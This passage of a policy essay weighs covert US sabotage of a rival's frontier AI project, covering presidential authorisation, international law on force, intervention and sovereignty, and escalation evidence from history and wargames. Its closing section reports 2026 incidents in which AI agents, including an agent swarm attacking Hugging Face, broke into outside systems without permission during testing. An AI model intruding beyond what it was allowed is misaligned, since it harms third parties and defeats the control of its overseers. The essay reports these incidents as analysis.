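A 2019 Canadian law fits AI sabotage unusually well. It allows the country's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, to disrupt the capabilities of a foreign state or organisation where they relate to international affairs, defence or security. The defence minister approves these "active cyber operations", but only if the foreign minister has requested or consented to them. The defence minister must also conclude that the operation is proportionate and that other means couldn't reasonably achieve its aim.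 The agency may not cause death or injury, either intentionally or through criminal negligence. Each authorisation lasts at most a year.

In Canada, as in Britain, an independent commissioner approves some spying in advance but not disruption. The best feature of the Canadian system is the requirement for the foreign minister's consent, which gives a veto to the person who would have to deal with the victim's government. The American State Department has had to fight for even a limited say. But Canada's prime minister could replace a minister who refused.

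### Who should decide

The president should have to personally approve any American sabotage of a frontier AI project, after hearing from people with the knowledge and standing to object. The table compares the main options for who takes part in the decision.

| Who takes part | Speed | Secrecy | Expertise | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The president alone | Minutes | Best | Poor | One clear name, but no check |
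| A cabinet group | Hours or days | Good | Strong on diplomacy and war, weak on AI | Shared inside one administration |
| Eight legislative leaders | About a day | Good | Usually weak on AI | An outside check without a veto |
| A technical panel | Days, if it already exists | Good if small | Best on AI | Weak, because nobody elects it |
| Allies | Days or weeks | Worst | Varies | Reaches people whom the operation may harm |

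The case for a president acting alone is strongest when there is no time to consult. A president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent because enemy missiles could arrive in about half an hour. Training runs, by contrast, last weeks, and saboteurs may need years to prepare. Two days of consultation would use up about 3% of a 65-day run. If recursive self-improvement compressed six months of progress into one, those two days would be worth about 12 days of ordinary research. That delay matters, but it would do little harm compared with attacking the wrong building.

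**A cabinet group** would bring in officials whose departments would have to deal with the consequences. Treasury officials had long opposed attacks on foreign banks because they feared retaliation against American ones, according to former officials cited by Axios. An agency focused on its target might have discounted that danger. The commerce secretary might ask what would happen if China attacked American data centres in return, and the secretary of state might know that Beijing was close to accepting an inspection. But these officials owe their jobs to the president, and in a frightened administration they may all make the same mistake.

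**Legislators** don't have that problem, since some of them belong to the other party. A president who can't trust eight legislative leaders with an operation has a weak claim to be acting for the country. If 200 officials already know about it, telling those eight increases the number by only 4%, which weakens the usual objection that legislators leak.

A more serious objection is that legislators may not understand what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't judge the programme without consulting staff. A senator told that a Chinese company had "automated its research" would have similar trouble judging that claim. Each of the eight leaders should be able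 to bring one suitably cleared adviser, and should see the evidence as well as the conclusion.

A law requiring congressional committee leaders to approve a covert operation would probably be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision, and the same reasoning would likely apply. A weaker law could require the president to answer the leaders' objections in writing before the operation began. The president could still go ahead, but there would be a record that the president had heard the objections.

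Existing systems lack **a technical panel**. The president's military and diplomatic advisers can judge what China might do after an attack, but few of them could tell a recursion from an ordinary training run. The panel should assess how likely it is that AI systems are doing nearly all the research, and whether sabotage would delay the project or a saved copy would let it resume within days. It should also assess whether a hidden fault could spread to hospitals or to other companies that use the model. Members should give their probabilities separately before discussing them, so that one confident expert doesn't sway the rest.

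Choosing those members would be difficult because the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for companies that would profit from a Chinese competitor's failure. Academics and staff from government laboratories have fewer conflicts of interest but may know less about the newest systems. A panel could take evidence from company engineers without letting them vote on the assessment. It would have to exist before a crisis, because new members can wait months for security clearances. It should only advise, because technical expertise doesn't qualify its members to weigh the risk of war.

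Whether to consult **allies** should depend on where the target is. If a Chinese company is training a model in China, telling several allied governments would increase the chance of a leak, although a president might still consult one or two that China could retaliate against. If the company rents its chips in Norway or Malaysia, the president should need the host government's consent. CyberScoop describes a related case, in which American forces might want to take a harmful Russian server in an uninvolved country offline before telling the host. An attack in progress might justify that haste, but a training run rarely would, and a host government that agreed with Washington could order the data centre to stop.

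These checks could all fail at once if everyone relied on the same bad report. In 2002 members of Congress could read the classified assessment of Iraq's weapons before voting on war, but reportedly only a handful read beyond the summary. The technical panel should therefore get the raw evidence and include one member assigned to argue that the project is harmless. Officials should also have to show the eight leaders any dissent, because their approval would be nearly worthless if they didn't know about it.

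### Why standing delegation is a poor fit

Presidents have good reasons to delegate some cyber operations. A commander who needs to block a criminal gang's server may have only minutes to act, and has probably seen many similar cases. The harm from a mistake is usually limited, and the president can set sensible rules for such operations in advance.

Sabotage of a frontier AI project has none of these features. No government is known to have done it, so there is no record of similar cases on which to base the rules. A mistake could bring retaliation from a nuclear power. The decision also depends on facts that change quickly, such as whether the rival has accepted talks or moved its best model to another site. At their recent rate of growth, the largest data centres would double in size more than three times in two years, so an approval that old would rest on a president's judgment about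 a very different industry.

Supporters of delegation can reply that a slow process is also dangerous. If officials did debate some proposals for years under Obama, an operation might have become useless before anyone approved it. But preparing in advance can remove much of that delay. An exercise like the one Stokes proposes would leave the president a narrower decision in a crisis. The law also already lets a president decide at once in an emergency and sign the finding within 48 hours. Even if a sudden recursion called for a fast decision, it wouldn't justify leaving the president out of it.

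Approval should come in two stages. The cabinet group could authorise spies to enter the project's network and learn what it was doing, and the technical panel would check their findings. Damaging anything would need separate approval from the president, which would lapse after perhaps two weeks or as soon as important evidence changed. Officials would then have to ask again rather than rely on approval from an earlier crisis.

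Any senior official in the chain who finds a serious error should be able to halt an operation without waiting for the president, even if that official could not have approved it. An unnecessary pause usually means a lost opportunity, which is far less serious than the war an unnecessary attack could start.

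## Whether international law permits it

A presidential finding has to comply with the Constitution and American statutes, but other countries will judge the operation by international law. International law comes from treaties, such as the UN Charter, and from custom, which is what states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Conti took his limits from the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight. Different rules cover whether one state may interfere with another in peacetime.

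### Corn and Jensen's argument

Gary Corn, formerly the top lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Eric Talbot Jensen have made the most direct legal case that a government could sabotage a rival's AI. In their summary for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to train AI.

Corn and Jensen consider what China has done, because that determines which excuses the United States has. If China's AI research were an armed attack, or about to become one, the United States could use force in self-defence, but they think this is extremely unlikely. If the research broke a lesser rule, the United States might be able to take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take against another state that has wronged it. They think that in most cases the research doesn't break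 such a rule. The United States would therefore usually need an operation that was lawful in itself.

Corn and Jensen believe that a carefully designed operation to corrupt data against China might break no rule of international law, depending on details such as where the data came from and how much it matters to China's progress. Corrupting data seldom does the kind of harm that counts as force, and it is a prohibited intervention only if it coerces China. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, just as they find none against spying. They add that they are not advocating such operations.

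They also point out that states have often sabotaged one another in peacetime. One of their examples is the Black Tom explosion of 1916, when German agents blew up munitions in New York harbour while the United States was still neutral. But in 1939 a claims commission held Germany responsible for the damage. The commission got its powers from a special treaty, so its ruling is weak evidence about the law in general. Still, Germany had denied causing the explosion rather than claiming a right to do so.

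The summary of Corn and Jensen's chapter covers force and intervention. The full chapter, in the Lieber Institute's book series, also covers sovereignty, where their conclusion is easiest to challenge.

### Three ways to sabotage one data centre

Suppose the United States wants to stop a training run at a private company's data centre in China. It has three options:

- **Spoil the run.** A hidden fault ruins the model but leaves the equipment unharmed.
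- **Destroy the chips.** The cooling fails, and thousands of chips overheat beyond repair.
- **Cut the power.** A substation that also supplies a hospital fails.

The company's private ownership doesn't take the data centre outside these rules, because a state's sovereignty extends to private infrastructure on its territory.

### When sabotage becomes force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Corn and Jensen list three exceptions: the target state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or a state defends itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. China wouldn't consent and could veto any Council resolution, which leaves self-defence.

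The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua that arming and training the rebels was a use of force but merely funding them was not. It also held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy, with breaches of sovereignty at the bottom, followed by unlawful intervention, force and armed attack.

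Most lawyers wouldn't call the spoiled training run a use of force, because it damages nothing physically and injures nobody. But France and the Netherlands don't rule out that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force, and the Dutch government mentions very serious financial or economic harm. One company's wasted training run would probably fall well short of that.

Destroying the chips is more likely to qualify as a use of force. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a cyber operation causing death, injury or significant destruction would likely be a use of force. Ruining thousands of chips should meet that test. But Corn and Jensen observe that no state has called Stuxnet a use of force, though many lawyers think it was. Governments may be less willing than lawyers to call an operation a use of force, even when it breaks machines.

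Lawyers would agree most readily on how to classify the power cut if patients died. It would then be a use of force, and a large number of deaths could make it an armed attack. The National goes further and treats Stuxnet and the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid as armed attacks. That seems too strong for Ukraine, where power was back within hours and no deaths were reported. Because the law classifies an operation by its effects, the answer might depend on whether the hospital's generators started, which an official couldn't know when approving the operation.

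The label affects how China could lawfully respond. Under the Nicaragua ruling, China could use force in self-defence only after an armed attack. But Koh restated a long-standing American view that self-defence may be available against any unlawful use of force. If the United States destroyed the chips, China could cite that view to justify a military response. A law professor interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War* proposes that states rule out armed responses to attacks on data that cause no direct physical injury to people or property. The proposal would rule out an armed response to the spoiled run, but not to the ruined chips.

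### Whether sabotage could be self-defence

Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement relies on self-defence, argue that superintelligence could pose a threat so large and fast that states would have to act pre-emptively. Corn and Jensen's narrower reading of the right of self-defence has more support. Israel said it had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

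Some governments interpret "imminent" more loosely. Britain and Australia have accepted that a state may sometimes act at its last chance to prevent an attack, even if it doesn't know exactly when the attack will come. This helps the case for sabotage if there is good evidence that a government means to use its AI to attack, but not much if the fear is that a company will lose control of its model, because the company isn't planning an attack. *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) explains that even after an armed attack, self-defence has to be necessary and proportionate.

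The draft agreement would have a better legal basis between its own members, because their promise not to retaliate comes close to consent. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent by treaty to future force against itself.

### Intervention and coercion

Sabotage that does not amount to a use of force may still be a prohibited intervention. In the Nicaragua case, the court defined this as coercion in matters that a state may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. A state may also decide for itself whether to develop advanced AI, unless a treaty limits it. China has publicly set out to lead the world in AI by 2030, so a private Chinese company's project may also be part of national policy.

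Lawyers disagree about what counts as coercion. On a narrow view, it means pressing a government to change a decision. The spoiled run wouldn't qualify, because nobody in Beijing would know that another government wanted anything. On a broader view, taking away the state's control over the matter is enough. Corn and Jensen accept either form, and they judge an operation by its intended outcome.

That test creates a problem for MAIM. An operation that made a Chinese model slightly worse might leave China free to pursue its policy, but one meant to stop China from building superintelligence at all would be intended to take that choice away. Announcing a red line would make the coercion more obvious, because the purpose of the threat is to change Beijing's decision. Secrecy may therefore make sabotage easier to defend legally, even though it weakens the deterrent.

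Britain relies heavily on the rule against intervention. In 2022 its attorney general, Suella Braverman, said that coercively disrupting essential medical services or energy supplies could break the rule. The power cut would probably break it even if no patient died. Lawyers would disagree more about the other two acts. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) argues that secretly corrupting data falls outside the British version of the rule because the government remains free to choose its policy. But that freedom is worth little if sabotage makes it impossible for the government to build a capability it has chosen.

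### The dispute over sovereignty

An operation that coerces nobody may still breach sovereignty, a state's right to control what happens on its own territory. Most governments that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. Others see it as a principle that underlies the rules on force and intervention but has no legal effect of its own. Corn and Robert Taylor, another former Pentagon lawyer, argued for the second view in a 2017 article.

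Kurosaki, a Japanese law professor, divides governments into three camps. The table applies their positions to the three acts, and its answers are inferences.

| Position | Spoiled run | Destroyed chips | Power cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unauthorised access is a breach (France, the African Union) | Breach on entry | Breach on entry | Breach on entry |
| Only significant harm is a breach (Canada, Germany and most Western states) | Disputed | Breach | Breach |
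| Sovereignty is not a separate rule (Britain) | Lawful unless it is an intervention | Unlawful if it is force or an intervention | Unlawful as an intervention, and perhaps as force |

China would probably call all three acts unlawful. In a 2021 statement, it said that unauthorised entry into networks that causes disruption or damage may breach sovereignty. The statement is reproduced in *Sovereignty*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

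Governments in the middle camp could reach different answers on the spoiled training run. Canada says that an operation probably doesn't breach sovereignty if the owner only has to restart a machine or reinstall its operating system. It would be a breach if the harm was significant and the owner had to repair or replace physical parts. Restarting from yesterday's saved copy is close to reinstalling, but a developer that loses 65 days of work has a stronger complaint. Germany accepts that substantial software failures may breach sovereignty. The Czech government considers the effect on national security and the economy, and Ireland says that interfering with data may be a breach.

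Kurosaki points out that the victim may also struggle to prove any harm. A corrupted model can appear to work normally for months, so under a rule based on effects the developer might have no complaint until the fault appeared. Under the French and African position, proof of the intrusion would be enough.

Corn and Jensen's conclusion therefore holds only if sovereignty isn't a separate rule, which few governments have said, or if the operation does too little harm to violate it. An operation that mild might slow China's progress slightly but is unlikely to stop a frontier project.

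Kurosaki thinks that custom is moving towards the strictest view. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) likewise argues that, since the African Union adopted its position, it has become very hard to maintain that harmless intrusions are lawful. Both may be right about the direction, but neither shows that the law has already changed. According to *Mapping the Position*, 27 states individually and the African Union's 55 members jointly have stated positions on sovereignty in cyberspace. That is at most 82 states, fewer than half the world's total, and they don't all agree. Major powers also continue to break into one another's networks.

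The United States has avoided taking a position on whether sovereignty is a separate rule of international law. In 2021 it said only that a cyber operation might break international law "in certain circumstances". This leaves it freer to act, but Kurosaki's main point is that it also leaves American AI projects with little legal protection, because a law that allowed the sabotage of a Chinese training run would also allow the sabotage of an American one.

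Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. Tsvetelina van Benthem suggests in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that such designations may affect how the sovereignty rule applies. Britain, however, doesn't accept that rule. Germany does, but it treats an attack on critical infrastructure only as a sign that the rule may have been breached.

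### Countermeasures against a rival's own breach

A state that has suffered an unlawful act may take countermeasures against the state responsible. These must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the wrongdoer comply with the law. Corn and Jensen recognise that the difficulty is identifying an unlawful act by China.

China may have a legal duty to control dangerous AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states must already guard against the danger, even if it is uncertain, partly because of their human rights obligations. If so, a government that let a company race towards superintelligence might be breaking the law. But the paper proposes enforcing the duty through cooperation and human rights tribunals, which are far milder than sabotage. The United States could face the same complaint about its own companies.

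Washington could instead point to Volt Typhoon's presence in American networks. But the known intrusions did little visible damage, so Washington would probably have to argue that unauthorised access alone violates sovereignty. Under that strict view of sovereignty, America's own preparations inside a Chinese data centre would also be unlawful unless they too were valid countermeasures.

The spoiled run is also flawed as a countermeasure because it gives Beijing no reason to withdraw its hackers if Chinese engineers blame an ordinary fault. Destroying the chips would be hard to justify even if it didn't count as force, because countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible.

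If the Chinese company rents chips in Norway or Malaysia, sabotage may breach the host country's sovereignty, and a countermeasure against China wouldn't excuse that. The acting state is also responsible for its mistakes. The Czech Republic says a state needn't publish its evidence before taking countermeasures, but may itself break the law if its assessment is wrong.

### Whether losing control of AI could justify a plea of necessity

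Unlike countermeasures, a plea of necessity doesn't require anyone to have broken the law first. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* sets out the conditions, which come from Article 25 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state or of the international community. A state can't use the plea if it helped to create the danger.

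The plea of necessity fits the fear of losing control of AI better than self-defence does, because it can excuse an act against a state that did nothing wrong, and the danger can come from a private company that means no harm. Survival is an essential interest, and a superintelligence beyond anyone's control would be a grave peril.

It is harder to show that the peril is imminent. The Dutch government requires a threat that is "imminent and objectively verifiable", and the Czech government wants the evidence available at the time to establish the threat clearly. The International Court of Justice applied a similar standard in 1997, after environmental fears had led Hungary to abandon a dam project it shared with Czechoslovakia. The court accepted that a distant danger could be imminent if it was certain enough to happen, but found the dangers Hungary feared too uncertain.

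A 10% chance of human extinction would probably fail the court's test because it is far from certain, even though the expected harm may be great enough to justify almost anything. Advocates of sabotage could answer that the peril is the risk itself, which already exists while the project runs. They would still have to prove that the risk was real and close, which is difficult because experts disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

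The "only way" condition is also demanding. The court rejected Hungary's plea partly because Hungary had other ways to deal with the danger, even if they cost more. A government that hadn't asked for an inspection or talks would have trouble showing that it had no alternative to sabotage. It would also have to explain how sabotage would protect anyone if the company could restart from a saved copy within days.

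China could argue that sabotage harmed its essential interests by wrecking a project vital to its economy and security. But if the project threatened everyone, stopping it would serve China's interests too. That answer wouldn't work if the United States feared only that China would become dominant, because stopping the project would then benefit the United States at China's expense.

A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, and this may be the hardest condition for the United States to meet. American companies are racing to build the same technology, and their progress gives Chinese companies a reason to hurry. A country without a frontier AI project would have a stronger plea but would usually be less able to carry out the sabotage.

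Governments accept the plea of necessity only reluctantly. Sweden says that it will rarely excuse a breach, and *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* warns that states could easily abuse it in cyberspace. France insists that measures taken under it remain peaceful. Most lawyers agree that necessity can't excuse a use of force, so it can't excuse the power cut if that kills patients, and it probably can't excuse destroying the chips. It might cover the spoiled training run, but only on much better evidence than anyone has published about a frontier AI project.

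Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, the articles on state responsibility leave open whether the acting state owes compensation for the damage. To make the plea, a government would also have to admit to the operation and explain its reasons, so it couldn't keep the sabotage covert.

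## Whether covert sabotage stays contained

A government that keeps its sabotage secret can't plead necessity, but its victim may feel less pressure to retaliate. Supporters of covert action often expect a rival that couldn't ignore a bombed data centre to tolerate a ruined training run. Past cases give them some support, though the victims rarely thought their survival was at stake.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

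In November 1950 Soviet pilots began fighting American pilots over Korea. They flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings, and their commanders kept them away from the front line to prevent their capture. American intelligence soon knew who they were, partly because it heard them speaking Russian on the radio. According to Small Wars Journal (2020), declassified documents show that American officials tried to keep the Soviet role secret too.

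The political scientist Austin Carson, in *Secret Wars* (2018), argues that rivals do this because both fear a larger war. If the public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing American airmen, President Truman would have faced demands to strike Soviet bases. Silence avoids stirring up hawkish opinion in this way, according to a Hudson Institute review. Moscow also showed, by hiding its role, that it wanted to keep the war limited, and Washington showed by its silence that it accepted those limits. Carson calls this collusion, but as Lawfare points out, he mostly means tacit cooperation.

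Secrecy can therefore limit escalation even when the victim's government isn't fooled. This matters because other major powers almost always detect covert interventions, according to the summary of Carson's book in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2018). For an official considering sabotage, it would matter most whether the public found out.

Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 suggests that silence can also help prevent retaliation for an attack on the victim's own soil. Israel said nothing in public, partly so that President Bashar al-Assad wouldn't feel forced to respond. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, denied having a reactor, and didn't retaliate. Israel acknowledged the attack only in 2018. But Syria was much weaker than Israel and had a reactor to hide. China would have no comparable reason to hide an attack on a well-known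 AI company.

Carson's theory is about foreign powers intervening in limited wars, so it applies only loosely to peacetime sabotage. The table compares his Korean case with an attack on a frontier AI project.

| | Soviet pilots in Korea | Sabotage of an AI project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the harm happens | A third country | Usually the victim's own country |
| Who discovers it | Armed forces and intelligence services | A private company, and perhaps its customers |
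| How the victim can see its limits | The pilots stay behind their own lines | An intruder in the network could do more damage at any time |
| What the victim might lose | Ground in a limited war | Its security as a great power |

Governments could keep the Korean secret because they controlled most of the evidence. But a private security firm in Belarus first identified Stuxnet, and researchers in other countries soon published what it did. Beijing could probably order a Chinese AI company to keep quiet about an attack, but Washington would find it harder to silence an American company that had investors, foreign customers and employees who talk to reporters. Chinese sabotage of an American project might therefore be harder to contain than American sabotage of a Chinese one.

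### Misreading, exposure and the wrong culprit

Tacit cooperation works only if the victim understands what the saboteur is trying to do. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* describes how a government may deny an operation in public with a diplomatic "wink". It calls the psychology of such signals an unexamined question at the heart of Carson's work. An American president might order sabotage to cause a one-month delay and consider it mild, but the Chinese would see only that someone had got into a power or cooling system and could probably do it again.

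In *Red Kraken*, an account of a wargame by the Washington think tank CSIS, China disrupts American ports for three days, and American leaders have to work out whether it is sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. The disruption matters because they lose time while they decide. Chinese leaders could face the same uncertainty if a data centre lost power during a crisis over Taiwan, even if the saboteur was targeting only the training run.

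Exposure can also end the silence that keeps an operation contained. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Washington claimed it was a weather aircraft, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. He had known about the flights for years, but once they were public he demanded an apology, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The United States was only spying, so a government caught sabotaging another country's most valuable technology should expect a worse reaction.

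Victims also blame the wrong party. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Twenty years later, Russian military hackers attacked the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Neither episode caused a war, but they show that officials in a crisis can suspect an adversary before they have any evidence, and that a capable attacker can fake evidence.

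In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is a large part of the danger because it makes miscalculation more likely. Covert sabotage would add to that uncertainty, since each side would have to guess who caused its accidents as well as how much progress its rival had made.

### What experiments and wargames have found

People are usually less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than to a bombing. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which a foreign attack did similar harm by different means. Respondents were less likely to support military retaliation against a cyberattack, even if they thought the harm was comparable.

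Cyberattacks seem more likely to provoke retaliation when they kill people. Shandler and colleagues (2022) showed invented television news reports of attacks on critical infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained this better than fear did. This evidence suggests that a saboteur is much less likely to face retaliation for spoiling a training run than for causing a power cut that kills hospital patients.

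Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), varied the type of attack, the damage, how certain the government was of the culprit, and how soon it knew. They found that secrecy affected support for retaliation more than the damage did. This fits Carson's view but also implies that secrecy may stop protecting against retaliation once the victim identifies the attacker.

Wargames come a little closer than public surveys to showing what a president or general secretary would do, because players have to make decisions and live with the results. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider and colleagues ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable its opponent's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable. Players who feared for their own systems didn't rush to use nuclear weapons. More worryingly,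 teams confident in their cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the opponent's nuclear forces. Officials with secret access to a rival's data centre might become overconfident in the same way.

Past cyber conflict between rival states has also been fairly limited. Valeriano and Maness (2014) found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had used cyberattacks against each other between 2001 and 2011, and most of the attacks were low-level. But states may have kept their attacks small because they feared what a large one would provoke. If so, the record is a poor guide to how a great power would respond to sabotage meant to take away its best chance at superintelligence.

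War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* criticizes most wargames for having few runs and poorly controlled conditions. It describes a test in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The countries avoided war in the first two versions, but the game turned nuclear when the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The test had only a few runs and no human players, but the warning applies to any game about AI. A designer who tells players that they must reach superintelligence first may be building the escalation into the rules.

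### Iran after Stuxnet

Iran may have retaliated for Stuxnet, but it was under so many pressures at the time that nobody can be sure. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over attacks on 46 companies, mostly in finance, between December 2011 and mid-2013. The attackers flooded banks' websites with traffic on at least 176 days, locking out customers and costing the companies tens of millions of dollars. American officials also blamed Iran for an August 2012 attack that erased data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

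The best evidence of retaliation is a National Security Agency briefing from April 2013, which The Intercept published two years later. It says intelligence showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. It links the Aramco attack instead to an April 2012 cyberattack on Iran's oil industry, which it says Iran had learned from.

The bank attacks may have had causes other than Stuxnet. The group that claimed them said it was angry about an American video insulting Islam, though American officials suspected this was a cover story. Western governments were also cutting Iran off from banks and oil buyers in 2012, which would explain the choice of targets at least as well as Stuxnet does. The attacks began about 18 months after Stuxnet was discovered, long enough for other grievances to build up. Iranian leaders probably saw the sabotage and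 the sanctions as parts of one campaign, so looking for a single cause may be pointless.

Whatever the motive, the exchange stayed limited for years. No one is known to have died in the attacks on the banks or Aramco, and Washington answered the bank attacks with criminal charges. But the attacks hit American banks and a Saudi company that had no part in Stuxnet. An official who approves sabotage of a Chinese training run should therefore consider possible harm to hospitals, ports and allies as well as to American AI companies. China is also far better prepared than Iran was in 2010. Volt Typhoon's hackers were already inside American infrastructure networks, so Beijing might not need 18 months to respond.

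### Games about the AI race

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026), an account of its game Breakwater, is the closest match to the problem. The game explores when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's progress towards AGI, how beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks that players will take, and what calms or worsens the competition. RAND describes its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They can suggest how a crisis might go wrong, but officials can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

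Players in older games have sometimes chosen force. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which teams play governments and other actors in the AI race. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Players put no real lives at risk, which may make them bolder than real leaders. Still, the result supports the fear that states will use force when they expect to lose the race.

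RAND also ran exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials who hold that belief would be the most tempted by sabotage, and they could also bypass the checks that might catch a mistake.

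RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* looked at the victim's side. In seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited American anger about AI and then led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack in time to respond. Slow attribution may prevent a hasty reprisal, but it can also lead leaders who think they can't wait to act on a guess.

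### When the victim thinks its survival is at stake

After Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges, Iran could replace them and try again. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was months from superintelligence and had just sabotaged their only chance to keep up, they might see no later opportunity to recover. Advocates of sabotage rely on governments having this fear, so they can't assume that the victim will respond as if it had lost ordinary equipment.

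The silence Carson describes also depends on both sides expecting to go on restraining each other. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rival states and finds that the threat of punishment weakens as AGI seems to get closer. A victim that expected its rival to win within months would likewise have less reason to keep quiet.

The sabotaged government might also choose not to retaliate openly. If it was confident of rebuilding, it might prefer to spend its money on repairs and security. It might fear that doing so would give the saboteur an excuse to destroy the rest of its project. Mazarr observes that great powers facing threats of subjugation have sometimes launched preventive wars, but the history doesn't support a much stronger claim.

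The victim can also retaliate against the attacker's data centres, as Russia and Ukraine have reportedly done in wartime. The United States has more to lose in such an exchange. If it disabled Huawei's site at Horinger and China disabled Colossus 2 in return, each would lose one site, but by Epoch AI's estimates the American loss would be about 14 times as large. The United States has more sites to fall back on, and protecting them as Frelinger and Mueller propose would reduce the damage. China could still call its retaliation proportionate while the United States saw it as a major escalation.

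This difference makes it hard to agree on what counts as an equal response. One side might count buildings, while the other counts chips or months of delay, or weighs the danger the original project posed. If each government thought its own response was modest and the other's excessive, the exchange could grow without either deciding to escalate.

### Whether a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response

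Wildeford and Delaney were right that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a cyberattack, but the review didn't commit the United States to one. Under the review, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, and nuclear command and warning systems. The definition depends on an attack's effects, so a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could qualify.

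The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons. It rejected a promise never to use them first and kept the option of using them against some very damaging non-nuclear attacks. No later public statement appears to have removed that option. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, though some American analysts doubt that the promise would hold if an attack threatened its nuclear forces. Russia revised its doctrine in 2024 to allow a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory.

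None of these policies makes nuclear retaliation likely if sabotage ruins a commercial training run. The danger would be greater if the data centre or its power supply also served the armed forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has warned about systems that support both nuclear and conventional forces. A state might attack such a system for a limited purpose, and the victim might think the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike. If an army ran part of its warning or command software on a company's chips, perhaps without the saboteur's knowledge, sabotaging those chips could cause the same mistake.

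RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how disrupting AI systems could affect stability between states. An official considering sabotage should therefore be cautious about relying on a low estimate of nuclear risk.

### When nobody ordered the attack

In 2026, companies' AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic had accidentally given three of its Claude models internet access during security tests. Kelley (2026), in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*, reports that each model took a different approach to breaking into outside systems. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

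The best-documented incident was an attack from July 11 to 13 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) attributes it to a swarm of OpenAI's own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. For several days, outsiders could see that somebody had carried out a coordinated attack, but not that it came from another American company's test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that safety restrictions also hindered the investigation by stopping the first AI models Hugging Face tried from analysing the attack commands.

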